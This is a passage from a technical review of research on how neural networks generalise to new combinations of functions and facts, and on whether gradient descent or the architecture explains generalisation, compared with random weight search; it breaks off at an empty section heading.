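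A list and a map both fit the training connections, and efficiency does not explain why the network learns the map. The map is no smaller than the list, because it needs a whole vector per node, while the list needs only one entry per connection and the star has one fewer connection than it has nodes. The researchers found geometric storage even when they trained on the connections alone, when they did not restrict the vectors to a few dimensions, and when the map was more complex than the list. In a much simpler two-layer network, they trace it to gradient descent on the ordinary error, which on its own makes the broadest patterns of the graph dominate the vectors. They leave open why it arises in transformers.

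The network's solution to the star task falls between the two kinds. The network has memorised individual connections, and it can answer questions about long chains of them without following the chain. However, a map gives only approximate distances and may indicate connections that do not exist. This solution probably also needs a graph with some large-scale structure. Wang and colleagues connected their entities at random, which leaves little structure for a map to capture.

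### Missing entries in a transition table

*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) tests whether networks can work out a missing fact from the others. Each of its artificial worlds has 1,024 states and a few actions, and each action leads from every state to some state. In one world, "left" is a random one-to-one table and "right" reverses it. If "left" leads from state 1 to state 2, then "right" must lead from 2 to 1, even if the network has never seen that entry. The researchers left out 5 per cent of the entries, choosing only ones that the rule and the remaining entries determine.

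Small networks were trained on the same two-action paths in two versions of a task. In one, the input included the state reached after the first action. In the other, the network saw only the starting state and the actions, and had to predict the final state. When the intermediate state was visible, transformers fitted every known entry but scored at chance on the missing ones, even with wider networks, larger worlds or longer training. When it was hidden, the transformers recovered at least 93 per cent of the missing entries.

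This is probably because a visible intermediate state turns each prediction into a separate lookup, which a plain table can handle. If the state is hidden, the network has to use its result from the first action as input to the second, a connection that Balesni and colleagues' models seemed to lack. Written steps help a model use the facts it has, but here, training with visible steps kept networks from learning how the facts are related.

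Generalisation again came late. The transformer reproduced all the training entries after 1,200 steps but took 16,000, about 13 times as many, to recover half of the missing ones. Wang and colleagues' factor of 50 is for reaching near-perfect accuracy, so the two delays are not directly comparable.

Hiding the intermediate state also worked for worlds in which the order of two actions does not matter, and for worlds in which one action equals two others in sequence. The average over these rules and several architectures was 96 per cent. The method failed completely for periodic rules, where repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start, even when the training paths were long enough to contain the full loop. Detkov and Thomson do not explain this failure. The missing entry may require a backward search. If three repetitions lead back to the start, finding the state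 after the first means looking for the state from which two more lead there. In the world of "left" and "right", this search would be unnecessary because the second action already supplies the reverse table.

Some missing entries can be inferred only after other missing entries have been. In a world where the order of actions does not matter, networks trained on two-action paths recovered 95 per cent of the entries that follow directly from the training data. They recovered 49 per cent of the entries that require one earlier round of inference, 15 per cent of those that require two and 5 per cent of those that require three. Training on four-action paths raised the 49 per cent figure to 95 per cent. The networks also learned these groups in order, and across the first four, each group took on average about twice as long as the previous one.

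Detkov and Thomson extended the comparison to pretrained language models with 270 million to 4 billion weights, which they fine-tuned on the family relations of 512 renamed people. Models trained on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" recovered about 1 per cent of the missing relations, while those trained on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" recovered 73 per cent of the missing grandparents. The second wording nearly states the answer, though, and in the artificial version of this task, removing such paths reduced the score from 92 to 50 per cent. Neither wording taught the models to infer a child from a parent, which has no single answer when a parent has several children. In artificial family trees, a 10 per cent chance of a second child lowered accuracy from 99 to 63 per cent.

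## Chains of functions: what the training set must contain

Detkov and Thomson got opposite results from the same kind of network by changing only what its training examples showed. Chains of functions let experimenters test the effect of training data more systematically, because they can list every possible chain and choose which to withhold. Step-by-step models can often handle thousands of new chains after training on a few dozen. Direct models often fail even when training includes most of the chains, and some of their apparent successes may be recall.

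### A hundred chains or two thousand

In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers to apply chains of five functions to strings of six symbols. Each position in the chain has its own five options, four random one-to-one tables and a function that does nothing, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 chains. Each table applies to each of the six symbols separately.

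Step-by-step models trained on about 30 to 100 of these chains were almost perfect on all 3,125. Even a single-layer network could do this. Its attention picks out the next function's name and the symbol to change, and the rest of the layer applies the table. Because the network outputs each result and takes it back as input, it can use the same layer for every step.

Direct models failed on new chains even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125 chains. Ramesh and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer per function could do the task directly, but they think gradient descent can settle on weights that fit only the training chains. They also point out that a direct model may need a copy of each function in several layers, as with the isolated facts in the two-step experiments. That can't be the whole reason for the failure here, because each table belongs to one position and a network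 needs only one copy of it.

Direct models did succeed on another task, which combined one of 25 tables with one of 25 ways of reordering the string. After training on 250 of the 625 combinations, they handled all the others. A table changes the symbols and a reordering changes their places, so a network can work out each without using the result of the other.

The training data mattered for step-by-step models too. They didn't learn to compose functions when trained only on single functions. If each function stayed in the same position throughout training, they also failed on chains that put functions in other positions. Adding 100 chains with moved functions to the training data helped, but the models still handled only part of the roughly four million chains that are possible when functions can move.

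### Different chains that compute the same function

A chain can be new to a network although the function it computes is not. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, call two chains composition equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a chosen set. Take "put the letters in alphabetical order" and "keep only the vowels":

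| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, then keep vowels | police → ceilop | ceilop → eio |
| Keep vowels, then sort | police → oie | oie → eio |

These two chains give the same output for every string. A direct model that has memorised the first as a single function only has to match the second to that function, rather than carry out two steps.

Other chains agree on only some inputs. Suppose "shift" replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, and z with a. "Sort, then shift" and "shift, then sort" agree unless the string contains a z, so they agree on about 77 per cent of strings of six different letters.

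Including a function that does nothing makes many chains equivalent. In a second version of their task, Ramesh and colleagues offered the same four tables at every position, and noted that the 3,125 chains then compute only 1,365 different functions. The models in that version worked step by step, so recalling an equivalent chain's final answer would not have been enough.

### Six random tables and six string operations

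Pruthi and colleagues built two data sets to distinguish composing functions from recognising an equivalent chain. The uniform set uses six random one-to-one mappings of the alphabet. They compared every pair of its chains on 1,000 random strings and found no two that computed the same function. The diverse set uses six string operations: shift, sort, keep the vowels, return the most frequent letter, join two strings, and join them while dropping repeated letters. Many chains of these operations are equivalent.

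Most of the networks were small three-layer transformers, and a 12-layer version showed similar trends. Chains contained between two and six different functions. The researchers trained each network on a random 80 per cent of the chains of one length, for 100 to 200 passes, and tested it on the rest. An answer counted as correct only if the whole string was right. In some experiments they also padded every chain to seven positions with the function that does nothing.

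| Functions | Padding | Direct models on new chains | Step-by-step models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tables | no | 0% at every length | nearly perfect |
| Random tables | yes | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| String operations | no | partly successful, especially with four to six functions | nearly perfect |
| String operations | yes | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |

The first two rows use the same tables. Padding improved the direct models' scores because it created chains that differ only in the position of an empty place. In a chain of six tables, one empty place can go in any of seven positions, which gives seven equivalent chains. If a random 80 per cent of all chains go into training, a withheld chain has on average 4.8 equivalents in the training set. This fits a further experiment, in which direct models needed to train on four or five chains from a group of equivalents before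 they could answer the others.

The networks in the first row fitted their training chains and got 90 to 100 per cent right on new strings for those chains, but they scored zero on held-out combinations of functions.

Storing whole chains takes little space in this task, because a chain of tables is itself a table with 26 entries. The 576 training chains of six tables therefore need 14,976 stored entries. A composing network that kept a copy of all six tables for each of six positions would need only 936. If training always led to the solution that stores less, the networks should have learned to compose. Such counts may be a poor guide to the weights a solution needs. Training may also have stopped too early, since the two-step fact networks of Wang, Yue and colleagues needed more than 1,100 passes to generalise.

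### Measuring recall

For the string operations, Pruthi and colleagues used 1,000 random strings to estimate how often each pair of chains gave the same output. They linked any two chains that agreed at least 1 per cent of the time and treated each connected group as an equivalence class. They could then split the chains so that no class appeared in both training and test, or deliberately put chains from the same class in both.

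With six operations, direct models got 0.4 per cent of the new chains right when none had an equivalent in training, 10 per cent when half did, and 78 per cent when all did. Even if all the correct answers in the half-overlap case came from chains with an equivalent, the models got only about a fifth of those chains right. An equivalent chain in training was therefore necessary in practice but not sufficient. Accuracy was lowest for small classes, presumably because they gave the network too few examples of the shared function. Fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3-1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion weights, showed the same pattern.

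One per cent is a very low bar, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stricter definitions of equivalence:

| Agreement needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy, no overlap | Accuracy, full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

In the last row, a test chain may agree with a training chain on almost 95 per cent of inputs and still count as having no equivalent, so the score of 84 per cent needn't involve any composition. A network that answered each new chain by running the most similar training chain could score at most the percentage in the first column. The scores without overlap stay below that limit in every row but the first, where 4 per cent slightly exceeds it. Recall could therefore explain nearly all of the networks' success, though this doesn't prove that they relied on it.

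Splitting by class could lower the score for reasons other than a failure to compose. Pruthi and colleagues show two of the 14 classes, and these differ mainly in which operations come last, so withholding a whole class may also withhold certain endings. The random tables are better evidence that direct models had not composed, because there the network failed on an ordinary random split, which avoids this problem.

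These results also change how to read some earlier scores. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the direct models of Ramesh and colleagues seemed to have limited success only because the average score included the training chains. A network that had only stored 2,000 of the 3,125 chains would score 64 per cent on that average. Pruthi and colleagues also attribute the apparent success to equivalences created by the padding, but this seems not to apply to the direct experiment. Each table had a fixed position in that experiment, so moving an empty place would change the function.

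### Which functions appear where

Even when no two chains are equivalent, a test chain can use a function where the network has hardly ever seen it. Module coverage describes how well the training chains cover the positions and neighbours that each function has in the test. For each position, Pruthi and colleagues compare the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ over functions f of P_test(f) · log( P_test(f) / P_train(f) )

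They then average D over the positions. If "sort" starts 90 per cent of training chains and "shift" the other 10 per cent, and the test reverses these shares, D for the first position is 0.8 · log 9, or about 1.76. D is zero if each function has the same share in training and test, and infinite if a function starts some test chains but no training chain.

A training set can include every function in every position and still lack adjacent pairs that appear in the test set. Suppose training contains "A, B", "B, C" and "C, A", and the test contains "B, A", "C, B" and "A, C". Every function appears once in each position in both sets, so the first measure is zero, yet no test pair occurred in training. A second measure therefore compares the frequencies of adjacent pairs in the two sets. In chains of two functions, a held-out combination is always an unseen pair, but a longer chain can be new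 even when every adjacent pair in it appeared in training.

To vary coverage, the researchers made some functions more likely at each position in training and the others more likely in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as the gap between positions widened, for both direct and step-by-step models. Among step-by-step models, accuracy fell more when positions were numbered from the start than when they were encoded as relative distances. With random tables, gaps between neighbours reduced accuracy only slightly until some pairs disappeared from training.

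The strongest bias also reduced the number of different training chains from 360 to 50, so part of the fall could have come from lack of variety. To check this, Pruthi and colleagues trained other networks on 50 randomly chosen chains. Poor coverage still explained a significant part of the fall for string operations, though less than before, and nearly all of it for random tables.

Coverage also helps explain why step-by-step models did well on chains of the same length as in training but not on much shorter ones. The researchers padded all of these chains to seven positions with a function that does nothing. This function appears once in a chain of six functions but five times in a chain of two, so in the shorter chain the network has to handle it in positions and next to neighbours that were rare in training.

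A network that writes out the steps doesn't always use them. With string operations, step-by-step models sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate strings. With random tables, where no equivalent chain could supply the answer, accuracy on the final string exactly matched accuracy on all the strings together.

### Predicting what a program returns

For a more realistic test, Pruthi and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with several human-written solutions to each. A model is given a program and an input and has to predict the output. Two programs that solve the same problem are equivalent in the sense used above, even if they work differently.

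In one study, researchers chose nine problems, each with six programs that solve it. They fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on 100,000 examples, varied whether the training data included four of the six programs for a problem, and tested the model on the remaining programs. Accuracy rose substantially when the training data included other solutions to the same problems, and only slightly when it did not. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the function names with random strings, so the model had not simply linked a name to a kind of answer.

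A few problems improved without any equivalent program in training, perhaps because other programs in the data did something similar. The programs also differ in length and in the libraries they use, and Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence alone explains the gains. The test covers nine problems, and its programs aren't built from a fixed list of functions, so it tests recall more than composition. It does show that a model can score well on an unfamiliar program because it was trained on the problem that program solves.

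### When scale is enough

The results for direct models look hard to reconcile with *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025), which found that plain feedforward networks generalised to new combinations once they were large enough and had trained on enough combinations. These networks were not required to write out intermediate steps.

In the main task, each module is a matrix of weights. A combination of modules defines a small network, whose output for an input x is

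y = Ω · ReLU( Σₖ zₖ Θₖ x )

where Θₖ is the matrix of module k, zₖ its strength, and Ω a final matrix that all combinations share. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The trained network receives x and a description of the modules and has to predict y. Success is measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average answer.

Performance improved as the researchers added modules, combined more of them at once or trained on a larger share of the combinations. The number of training combinations needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of combinations. Larger networks also did better, although they had more capacity to memorise. With 16 modules, three active at a time, R² on new combinations was between 0.95 and 1.00 whether the network received the list of modules, an instruction in words, a scrambled code or only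 a few worked examples.

Some of these experiments withheld more than 99 per cent of the combinations, but a training set that small can still include each module and each pair of modules many times. For example, choosing 6 of 32 modules gives about 906,000 combinations. A random one in a thousand of these would include each module about 170 times and each pair about 27 times.

Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can represent the compositional solution with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules. Storing every combination instead requires a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the number of active modules. They suggest that this difference may explain their results, but acknowledge that they have not proved that gradient descent will find the smaller solution.

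### What the combinations must connect

Scale helped only when the training combinations met two conditions. Every module had to appear, which Redhardt and colleagues call compositional support. The modules also had to be connected, so that no group of them appeared only with each other. A simple sum shows why:

- If training shows only A + C = 5 and B + D = 9, then A + D could be anything. Raising A by one and lowering C by one leaves both training sums unchanged.
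- If training also shows B + C = 7, then A + D must be 5 + 9 − 7 = 7.

The condition comes from Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*. They prove that a network with the same modular structure as the system that generated its training data can recover the modules, up to a linear transformation, without training on exponentially many combinations. Redhardt and colleagues extend the theory's negative result to networks of any design. If the modules aren't connected, several rules in the same family fit all the training data but give different outputs on the rest.

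Breaking either condition reduced the scores in their experiments, as did having a few modules that rarely appeared. Having a few unusually common modules did not, so the problem was too little training on some modules rather than the imbalance itself.

Not every task requires connection. In CTL++, bidirectional LSTMs composed tables across groups that were never mixed in training, but they had also trained on each table by itself, which determines what each table does. In the sums, this is like being told the values of A, B, C and D.

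### More pictures or more combinations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image networks to name two properties of a picture, such as its colour and digit, and tested how much data they needed to handle new combinations of familiar values. When each property had three values, and each value appeared in training with only two values of the other property, digit recognition accuracy fell by about 78 percentage points on new combinations of colour and digit.

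Increasing the number of possible values or the number of combinations in training improved accuracy on combinations left out of training. When training covered more than three quarters of the combinations, this accuracy exceeded 90 per cent on most data sets. Training on up to four times as many pictures of the same combinations still left a gap of 60 to 80 points. The researchers conclude that more training data helps only when it adds variety.

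The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because each value in the experiment on quantity appeared in only one combination. For example, every red digit might be a 3 and every 3 red. A network could then name both properties by looking only at the colour, and training on more red 3s would not correct this. The experiment shows that more pictures can't separate two properties that always occur together, but it provides little evidence about whether more pictures would help once the combinations are varied.

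Uselis and colleagues also found that, as variety increased, the network's internal vector for a picture became closer to a sum of vectors, one for each property. If the sum is exact and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent, seeing each value in two combinations is enough to generalise to the rest. As above, adding the vectors for "red square" and "blue circle" and subtracting the one for "red circle" gives the vector for "blue square". Pretrained image models had this structure only partly. They did better than networks trained from scratch but still improved with more combinations.

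These image scores are optimistic because the researchers used the test set to choose when to stop training. They did this to see the best the networks could achieve.

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) varied the vocabulary size in a robot experiment but always trained on a third of the commands. Success on the other commands fell from 85.1 per cent with 17 words to 29 per cent with 11. Each verb appeared in about ten training commands with the larger vocabulary and four with the smaller. The total number of training commands also fell, from 60 to 16, so either change could be the cause.

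### Where the findings conflict

"Scale" refers to different things in these experiments, and so does "combining":

| Experiment | What the network combines | What increased | Effect on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues, direct models | five tables in sequence | number of training chains, up to 2,000 of 3,125 | still failed |
| Pruthi and colleagues, direct models | six string operations in sequence | share of test chains with an equivalent in training | accuracy rose from near 0 to 78% |
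| Redhardt and colleagues | a sum of modules | number of combinations, size of network | large improvement |
| Uselis and colleagues | two visible properties | pictures per combination | little improvement |
| Uselis and colleagues | two visible properties | number of combinations | large improvement |

The findings of Redhardt et al. and Uselis et al. are compatible. When Redhardt et al. increased the data, they added new combinations, which Uselis et al. call variety.

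The success with sums of modules is also consistent with the failure with random tables. In a sum, no module uses another module's result, and the order doesn't matter. A chain of tables requires the network to pass an intermediate symbol from one function to the next, in a form the next function can use. Redhardt and colleagues report that transformers needed even less data than feedforward networks on their task, so architecture alone is unlikely to explain the different outcomes.

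There is a real conflict over a broader claim. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that direct models fail on chains that compute new functions. Three results already discussed are exceptions:

- The direct models of Ramesh and colleagues learned to combine tables with reorderings. All 625 combinations compute different functions, and a network that had stored only the 250 training combinations would get about 40 per cent right overall.
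- Ali's small transformers got most held-out pairs of random permutations right, but only with well-chosen weight decay.
- In the experiments of Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, an ordinary transformer was perfect on new items with up to five random tables, after too few examples of each long chain to store the function it computes.

Ali's result is the hardest to explain by the data alone, because the training pairs stayed the same and only the weight decay changed. Pruthi and colleagues describe only one strength of weight decay for their small networks. Their zero is reliable for those settings, but other settings might well have produced composition from the same chains. The data restrict which solutions can succeed, and the optimiser's settings affect which of those a network learns.

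### Why the final answer reveals little about the steps

A direct model's training error measures only how far its final output is from the correct answer, so a change to an early step affects the error only through all the later steps. If those steps are still wrong, improving the early step hardly reduces the error, and the gradient towards that improvement is small.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, make this precise for a task that mixes two kinds of table:

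answer = σₖ( πₖ( … σ₂( π₂( σ₁( π₁(x) ) ) ) … ) )

Each π is a hidden one-to-one table over N symbols that the network has to learn. Each σ is another one-to-one table, given in the input and chosen at random for each example. Because the σ tables change, the network cannot store the whole chain as a single function.

Imagine a learner that already has the right structure, but whose hidden tables are each correct in only a share a of their entries. Its advantage over guessing is

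accuracy − 1/N = (1 − 1/N) · rᵏ, with r = (N·a − 1) / (N − 1)

With five symbols and two correct entries per table, r is 0.25, so each further step cuts the advantage to a quarter. The last column gives the number of examples at which this advantage equals one standard error, roughly the smallest sample in which it might be noticeable. (The calculation is an illustration and does not come from the paper.)

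| Hidden tables in the chain | Accuracy | Advantage over guessing | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20 points | 4 |
| 2 | 25% | 5 points | 64 |
| 4 | 20.3% | 0.3 points | about 16,000 |
| 8 | 20.001% | 0.001 points | about 1 billion |

With eight tables, fully correcting one would raise accuracy by less than 0.004 percentage points, so a learner that improves one table at a time gets almost no signal that it is making progress.

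The theorem of Wang, Nichani and colleagues covers all learners in the statistical query model, which work with averages over many examples, with each average accurate only to within some error. They use this model to approximate gradient descent, since a gradient is also an average. The number of queries or examples such a learner needs grows exponentially with the length of the chain, though roughly N·k examples contain enough information for a learner with unlimited computing time.

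The result assumes that the input tables are uniformly random and that the learner trains only on chains of the full length. It also concerns only growth with chain length, so it doesn't explain why the direct models of Pruthi and colleagues failed on chains of just two tables. Those networks had enough signal to learn every training chain, but nothing led them to break the chains into parts.

Parity is an older example of the same difficulty. The input is a row of d bits, and the task is to determine whether the number of ones among k hidden positions is odd. Suppose the positions are 3, 8 and 15, and a learner has found the first two. The third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the parity of the first two matches the answer exactly half the time, and the partial solution seems no better than guessing. Wang, Nichani and colleagues note that the complexity in the statistical query model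 again grows exponentially with k. They add that parity is not inherently a composed task, because a shallow network can represent it, whereas their own chains are thought to need a deeper one.

### Short chains make long ones learnable

In theory, training on shorter chains removes the exponential growth in training requirements. A transformer needs only about log₂ k layers for the task, because each layer can double the length of the chain computed so far. The first layer learns single steps, each a hidden table followed by an input table. The second joins two single steps, the third joins two double steps, and so on. Wang, Nichani and colleagues trained on chains of one, two, four and eight steps in turn, and proved that the number of examples needed then grows only polynomially with N and k.

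Short chains don't have to be presented before long ones. If all lengths are mixed from the start, the upper layers at first receive no useful gradient, because the lower layers don't yet produce meaningful outputs. Once the first layer has learned single steps, the second can learn to combine them. The network therefore learns short chains before long ones by itself.

The proofs apply to a simplified, attention-only transformer, with parts of each layer fixed in advance to suit the solution. A standard transformer trained with Adam gave similar results in a small experiment. It learned chains of four when its 100,000 training examples also included chains of one and two, but failed when trained on chains of four alone. The experiment tested no chains longer than four, so it gives little evidence about whether the benefit extends to longer ones.

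Writing out the steps helps for a related reason. When a network has to write the first intermediate result, the error on that result depends only on the first step, whatever mistakes follow. Wang, Nichani and colleagues cite work showing that a one-layer transformer can learn parity this way without the number of examples growing exponentially with k. This would also help explain why the step-by-step models of Ramesh and colleagues needed so few chains.

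Short chains may also explain part of the conflict over direct models. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber trained on chains of every length from one to five, while Pruthi and colleagues trained each direct model on a single length. But a few short chains do not seem to be enough. In the direct experiment of Ramesh and colleagues, 20 of the 3,125 chains contain a single table and 160 contain two. A random sample of 2,000 would include about 13 chains with one table and 102 with two, yet the networks still failed. Nobody in these studies varied the share of short chains while keeping the tables, the network and the amount of training fixed. Doing so would show how many short chains a direct model needs.

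## Finding weights without gradient descent

Gradient descent produced nearly all the networks discussed so far, and these networks often failed to compose. Gradient descent may be biased against compositional solutions, or these solutions may be so rare among the weights that fit the data that almost any search would miss them. Comparing gradient descent with an unbiased search can help to distinguish these explanations. Researchers have made this comparison mostly with image classifiers, and their results conflict.

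### Guess-and-check

The simplest such search is guess-and-check. It draws all of a network's weights at random, tests the network on the training examples, and repeats with new weights until the network makes no mistakes.

Let P(f) be the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f. For a training set S, guess-and-check returns a function f that fits S with probability

P(f) / (the sum of P(g) over all functions g that fit S)

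and never returns one that doesn't fit. The training examples only rule functions out. Among those that remain, the odds are the same as before, so functions with many weight settings dominate. Statisticians would call this the Bayesian posterior, with P(f) as the prior.

A network with three weights is enough to show how uneven P(f) can be. Suppose it outputs 1 if a·x + b·y + c is greater than zero and 0 otherwise, where the inputs x and y are 0 or 1 and each weight is −1, 0 or 1. There are 27 weight settings:

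| Function | Number of weight settings |
|---|---|
| always 0 | 12 |
| always 1 | 4 |
| 1 only if both inputs are 1 | 1 |
| each of ten other functions | 1 |

Suppose the training set gives the answer 0 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Two functions fit this data, "always 0" and "1 only if both inputs are 1". Guess-and-check returns the first with probability 12/13, or 92 per cent. It favours the simpler function without any explicit rule to do so, because most changes to the weights leave that function unchanged. If the second function is the correct one, this bias makes guess-and-check wrong 12 times out of 13.

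The differences are much greater in larger networks. Suppose each weight can take two values. A solution that needs particular values for 20 weights and leaves the rest free has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many settings as one that needs particular values for 30. Pakman and colleagues summarise earlier work in which the probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its description became longer.

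They also explain why such a bias helps generalisation. If a single guess computes the correct function with probability p, guess-and-check tries at most 1/p functions on average before it stops. A function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs passes n random examples with probability 0.9ⁿ. If p is one in a million and there are 200 examples (invented figures), the chance that any of a million such functions passes is below 0.1 per cent. The number of examples needed grows with log 1/p, which also appears in Wilson's bound. Like that bound, the argument does not cover held-out combinations.

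### Early evidence for the volume hypothesis

Mingard and colleagues compared the probability that SGD finds each function with that function's Bayesian posterior probability. A strong bias in SGD toward particular functions would make the two differ. Across several standard networks and data sets, the two probabilities correlated closely, and a tiny fraction of functions dominated both. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias, though it may have smaller effects.

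Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested real guess-and-check and pattern search, neither of which uses gradients. With few training examples, both methods reached about the same test accuracy as SGD. The researchers knew that much worse solutions existed because they had deliberately trained small networks to fit 11 examples and fail on five others. Ordinary training did not find such solutions, and apparently neither did random guessing. They concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser, and proposed the volume hypothesis as the explanation.

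### The same comparison with smaller initial weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that Mingard and colleagues relied on an approximation for infinitely wide networks. They also repeat the experiment of Chiang and colleagues and trace its result to the initial weights. Their main example uses 16 handwritten 0s and 7s, and 2,000 small convolutional networks for each method.

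| Initial weights | Guess-and-check | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| uniform between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiment | 82.8% | 83.6% |
| standard scale | about the same | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because doubling all the weights in a layer of these networks doubles the scores of both classes, so the same class still has the higher score. Scale matters a great deal for SGD, because large weights produce large scores. The cross-entropy loss is 0.64 when the correct class leads by 0.1, but only 0.00005 when it leads by 10. A network with large initial weights therefore has almost no loss once it classifies every example correctly, and its weights hardly change after that. With smaller weights, training continues and moves the boundary between the classes further from the examples.

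Guess-and-check and SGD differ in when they stop as well as in how they search. Guess-and-check stops at the first fit, while Peleg and Hein ran SGD for 60 epochs. Mingard and colleagues had stopped SGD at the first epoch without errors, which may be one reason they found a smaller difference between the methods. But stopping time does not fully explain the difference in generalisation, because SGD networks had margins similar to those of the guessed networks after a single epoch, and still generalised better at equal margins.

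Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. Almost all of these networks improved, although they already fitted the training set. This is fairly direct evidence that, with so few examples, SGD reaches solutions that are unusual among all the weights that fit.

Both methods seem unable to find some good solutions. When Peleg and Hein trained their narrowest network on 400 images, it generalised well. Those weights would also have fitted a much smaller training set drawn from the same images, but SGD did not find weights this good from the smaller set alone.

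The main weakness of the comparison is its small scale. A classifier that answers at random gets 16 two-class examples all right once in 65,536 attempts, and 30 ten-class examples once in 10³⁰. Peleg and Hein therefore used only two classes and at most 32 training images.

### Counting weight settings instead of guessing them

*High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with larger training sets. Entropy here is the logarithm of the number of weight settings with a given property. The paper reports that, at low training error, settings that generalise fill more of weight space than those that don't, and that typical settings usually do better than the ones SGD finds. The advantage was larger in narrow networks.

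Pakman and colleagues suspected that the two sides disagreed because they had used different amounts of data, so they tested sizes in between. They restricted each weight to +1 or −1. Their base network has 75,958 weights and so 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings, too many to check individually. They instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Physicists developed this algorithm in 2001 to count the states of a material at each energy.

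Imagine a grid with one cell for each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm keeps an estimate for every cell, at first 1, and walks through the weight settings as follows:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine.
2. Measure the training and test accuracy of the changed network to find its cell.
3. Divide the estimate for the old cell by the estimate for the new one. Accept the change with this probability, or always if the ratio is above 1.
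4. Multiply the estimate for the cell where the walk now stands by a factor, at first about 2.72.
5. When the walk has visited all cells about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and continue, until the factor is almost exactly 1.

If the old cell has an estimate of 10 and the new one an estimate of 1,000, the algorithm accepts the move one time in a hundred. At first the walk spends most of its time in the cells with the most settings. Their estimates therefore grow fastest, and the algorithm then accepts fewer moves into them. The visits even out once the estimates are proportional to the true numbers of settings.

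To save time, Pakman and colleagues covered only settings with at most five training errors and a range of about ten percentage points in test accuracy. They ran several walks in parallel on overlapping parts of the grid and sometimes swapped networks between them. The longest run still took 645 hours.

The next table gives the results for the base network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. The random score is the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training image. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the training images in each step. The last column is the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

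| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The shrinking gap in error between random fits and networks trained by gradient descent supports this, but the ratio of their errors on MNIST does not. With 30 MNIST images, a typical random fit made 1.7 times as many mistakes as a network trained by gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. The ratio rose for all three architectures on MNIST but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of pictures of clothing, so Fashion-MNIST is better evidence for the conclusion.

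The trend is also clearer from 30 to 300 images than from 300 to 600. For a deeper network on MNIST, the gap fell from 25.7 to 8.3 points and then rose to 12.6. When training used small batches instead of the full set, the gap rose from 300 to 600 images in three of six cases, but only by about a point or less, well within the variation between runs. The results don't show whether the gap would close completely with tens of thousands of images.

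In the same experiment, full-batch gradient descent scored higher on average than SGD in 16 of 18 comparisons. The advantage is therefore unlikely to come from grouping examples randomly into batches, and more likely to come from using gradients.

Pakman and colleagues found that, as the training set grew, most weight settings that fit it had test accuracies in a narrower range. They object to volume as a basic explanation of generalisation, because whether a setting "generalises well" depends on the test data as well as the training set. This matters particularly for composition, because weights that pass a test on held-out inputs may fill a large part of weight space while those that pass a test on held-out combinations fill almost none of it.

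### Conflicting effects of width and depth

If the architecture determined how guess-and-check generalises, changing its width or depth should have a consistent effect. The results so far do not agree:

| Networks | Effect of greater width on random fits | Effect of greater depth on random fits |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein: small image classifiers | little change | worse |
| Pakman and colleagues: image classifiers with two-valued weights | usually slightly better | mixed |
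| Matrix factorisation (theorems) | worse | better |

Matrix factorisation is a common test case in neural network theory. The model is a product of several matrices, trained to fit incomplete information about a target matrix. Theorists have proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as these matrices become wider, and that it does worse than gradient descent when they are wide. They have also proved that it generalises better as the number of matrices grows.

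The theorems are exact but concern a much simpler model than the experiments do. They show that architecture alone does not always make random fits as good as trained ones. In Peleg and Hein's experiments on image classifiers, wider networks did better after SGD but not after guess-and-check, so SGD must account for the gain. Deeper networks did worse after guess-and-check and either worse or the same after SGD, so the harm probably came from the architecture.

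### The space around a single network

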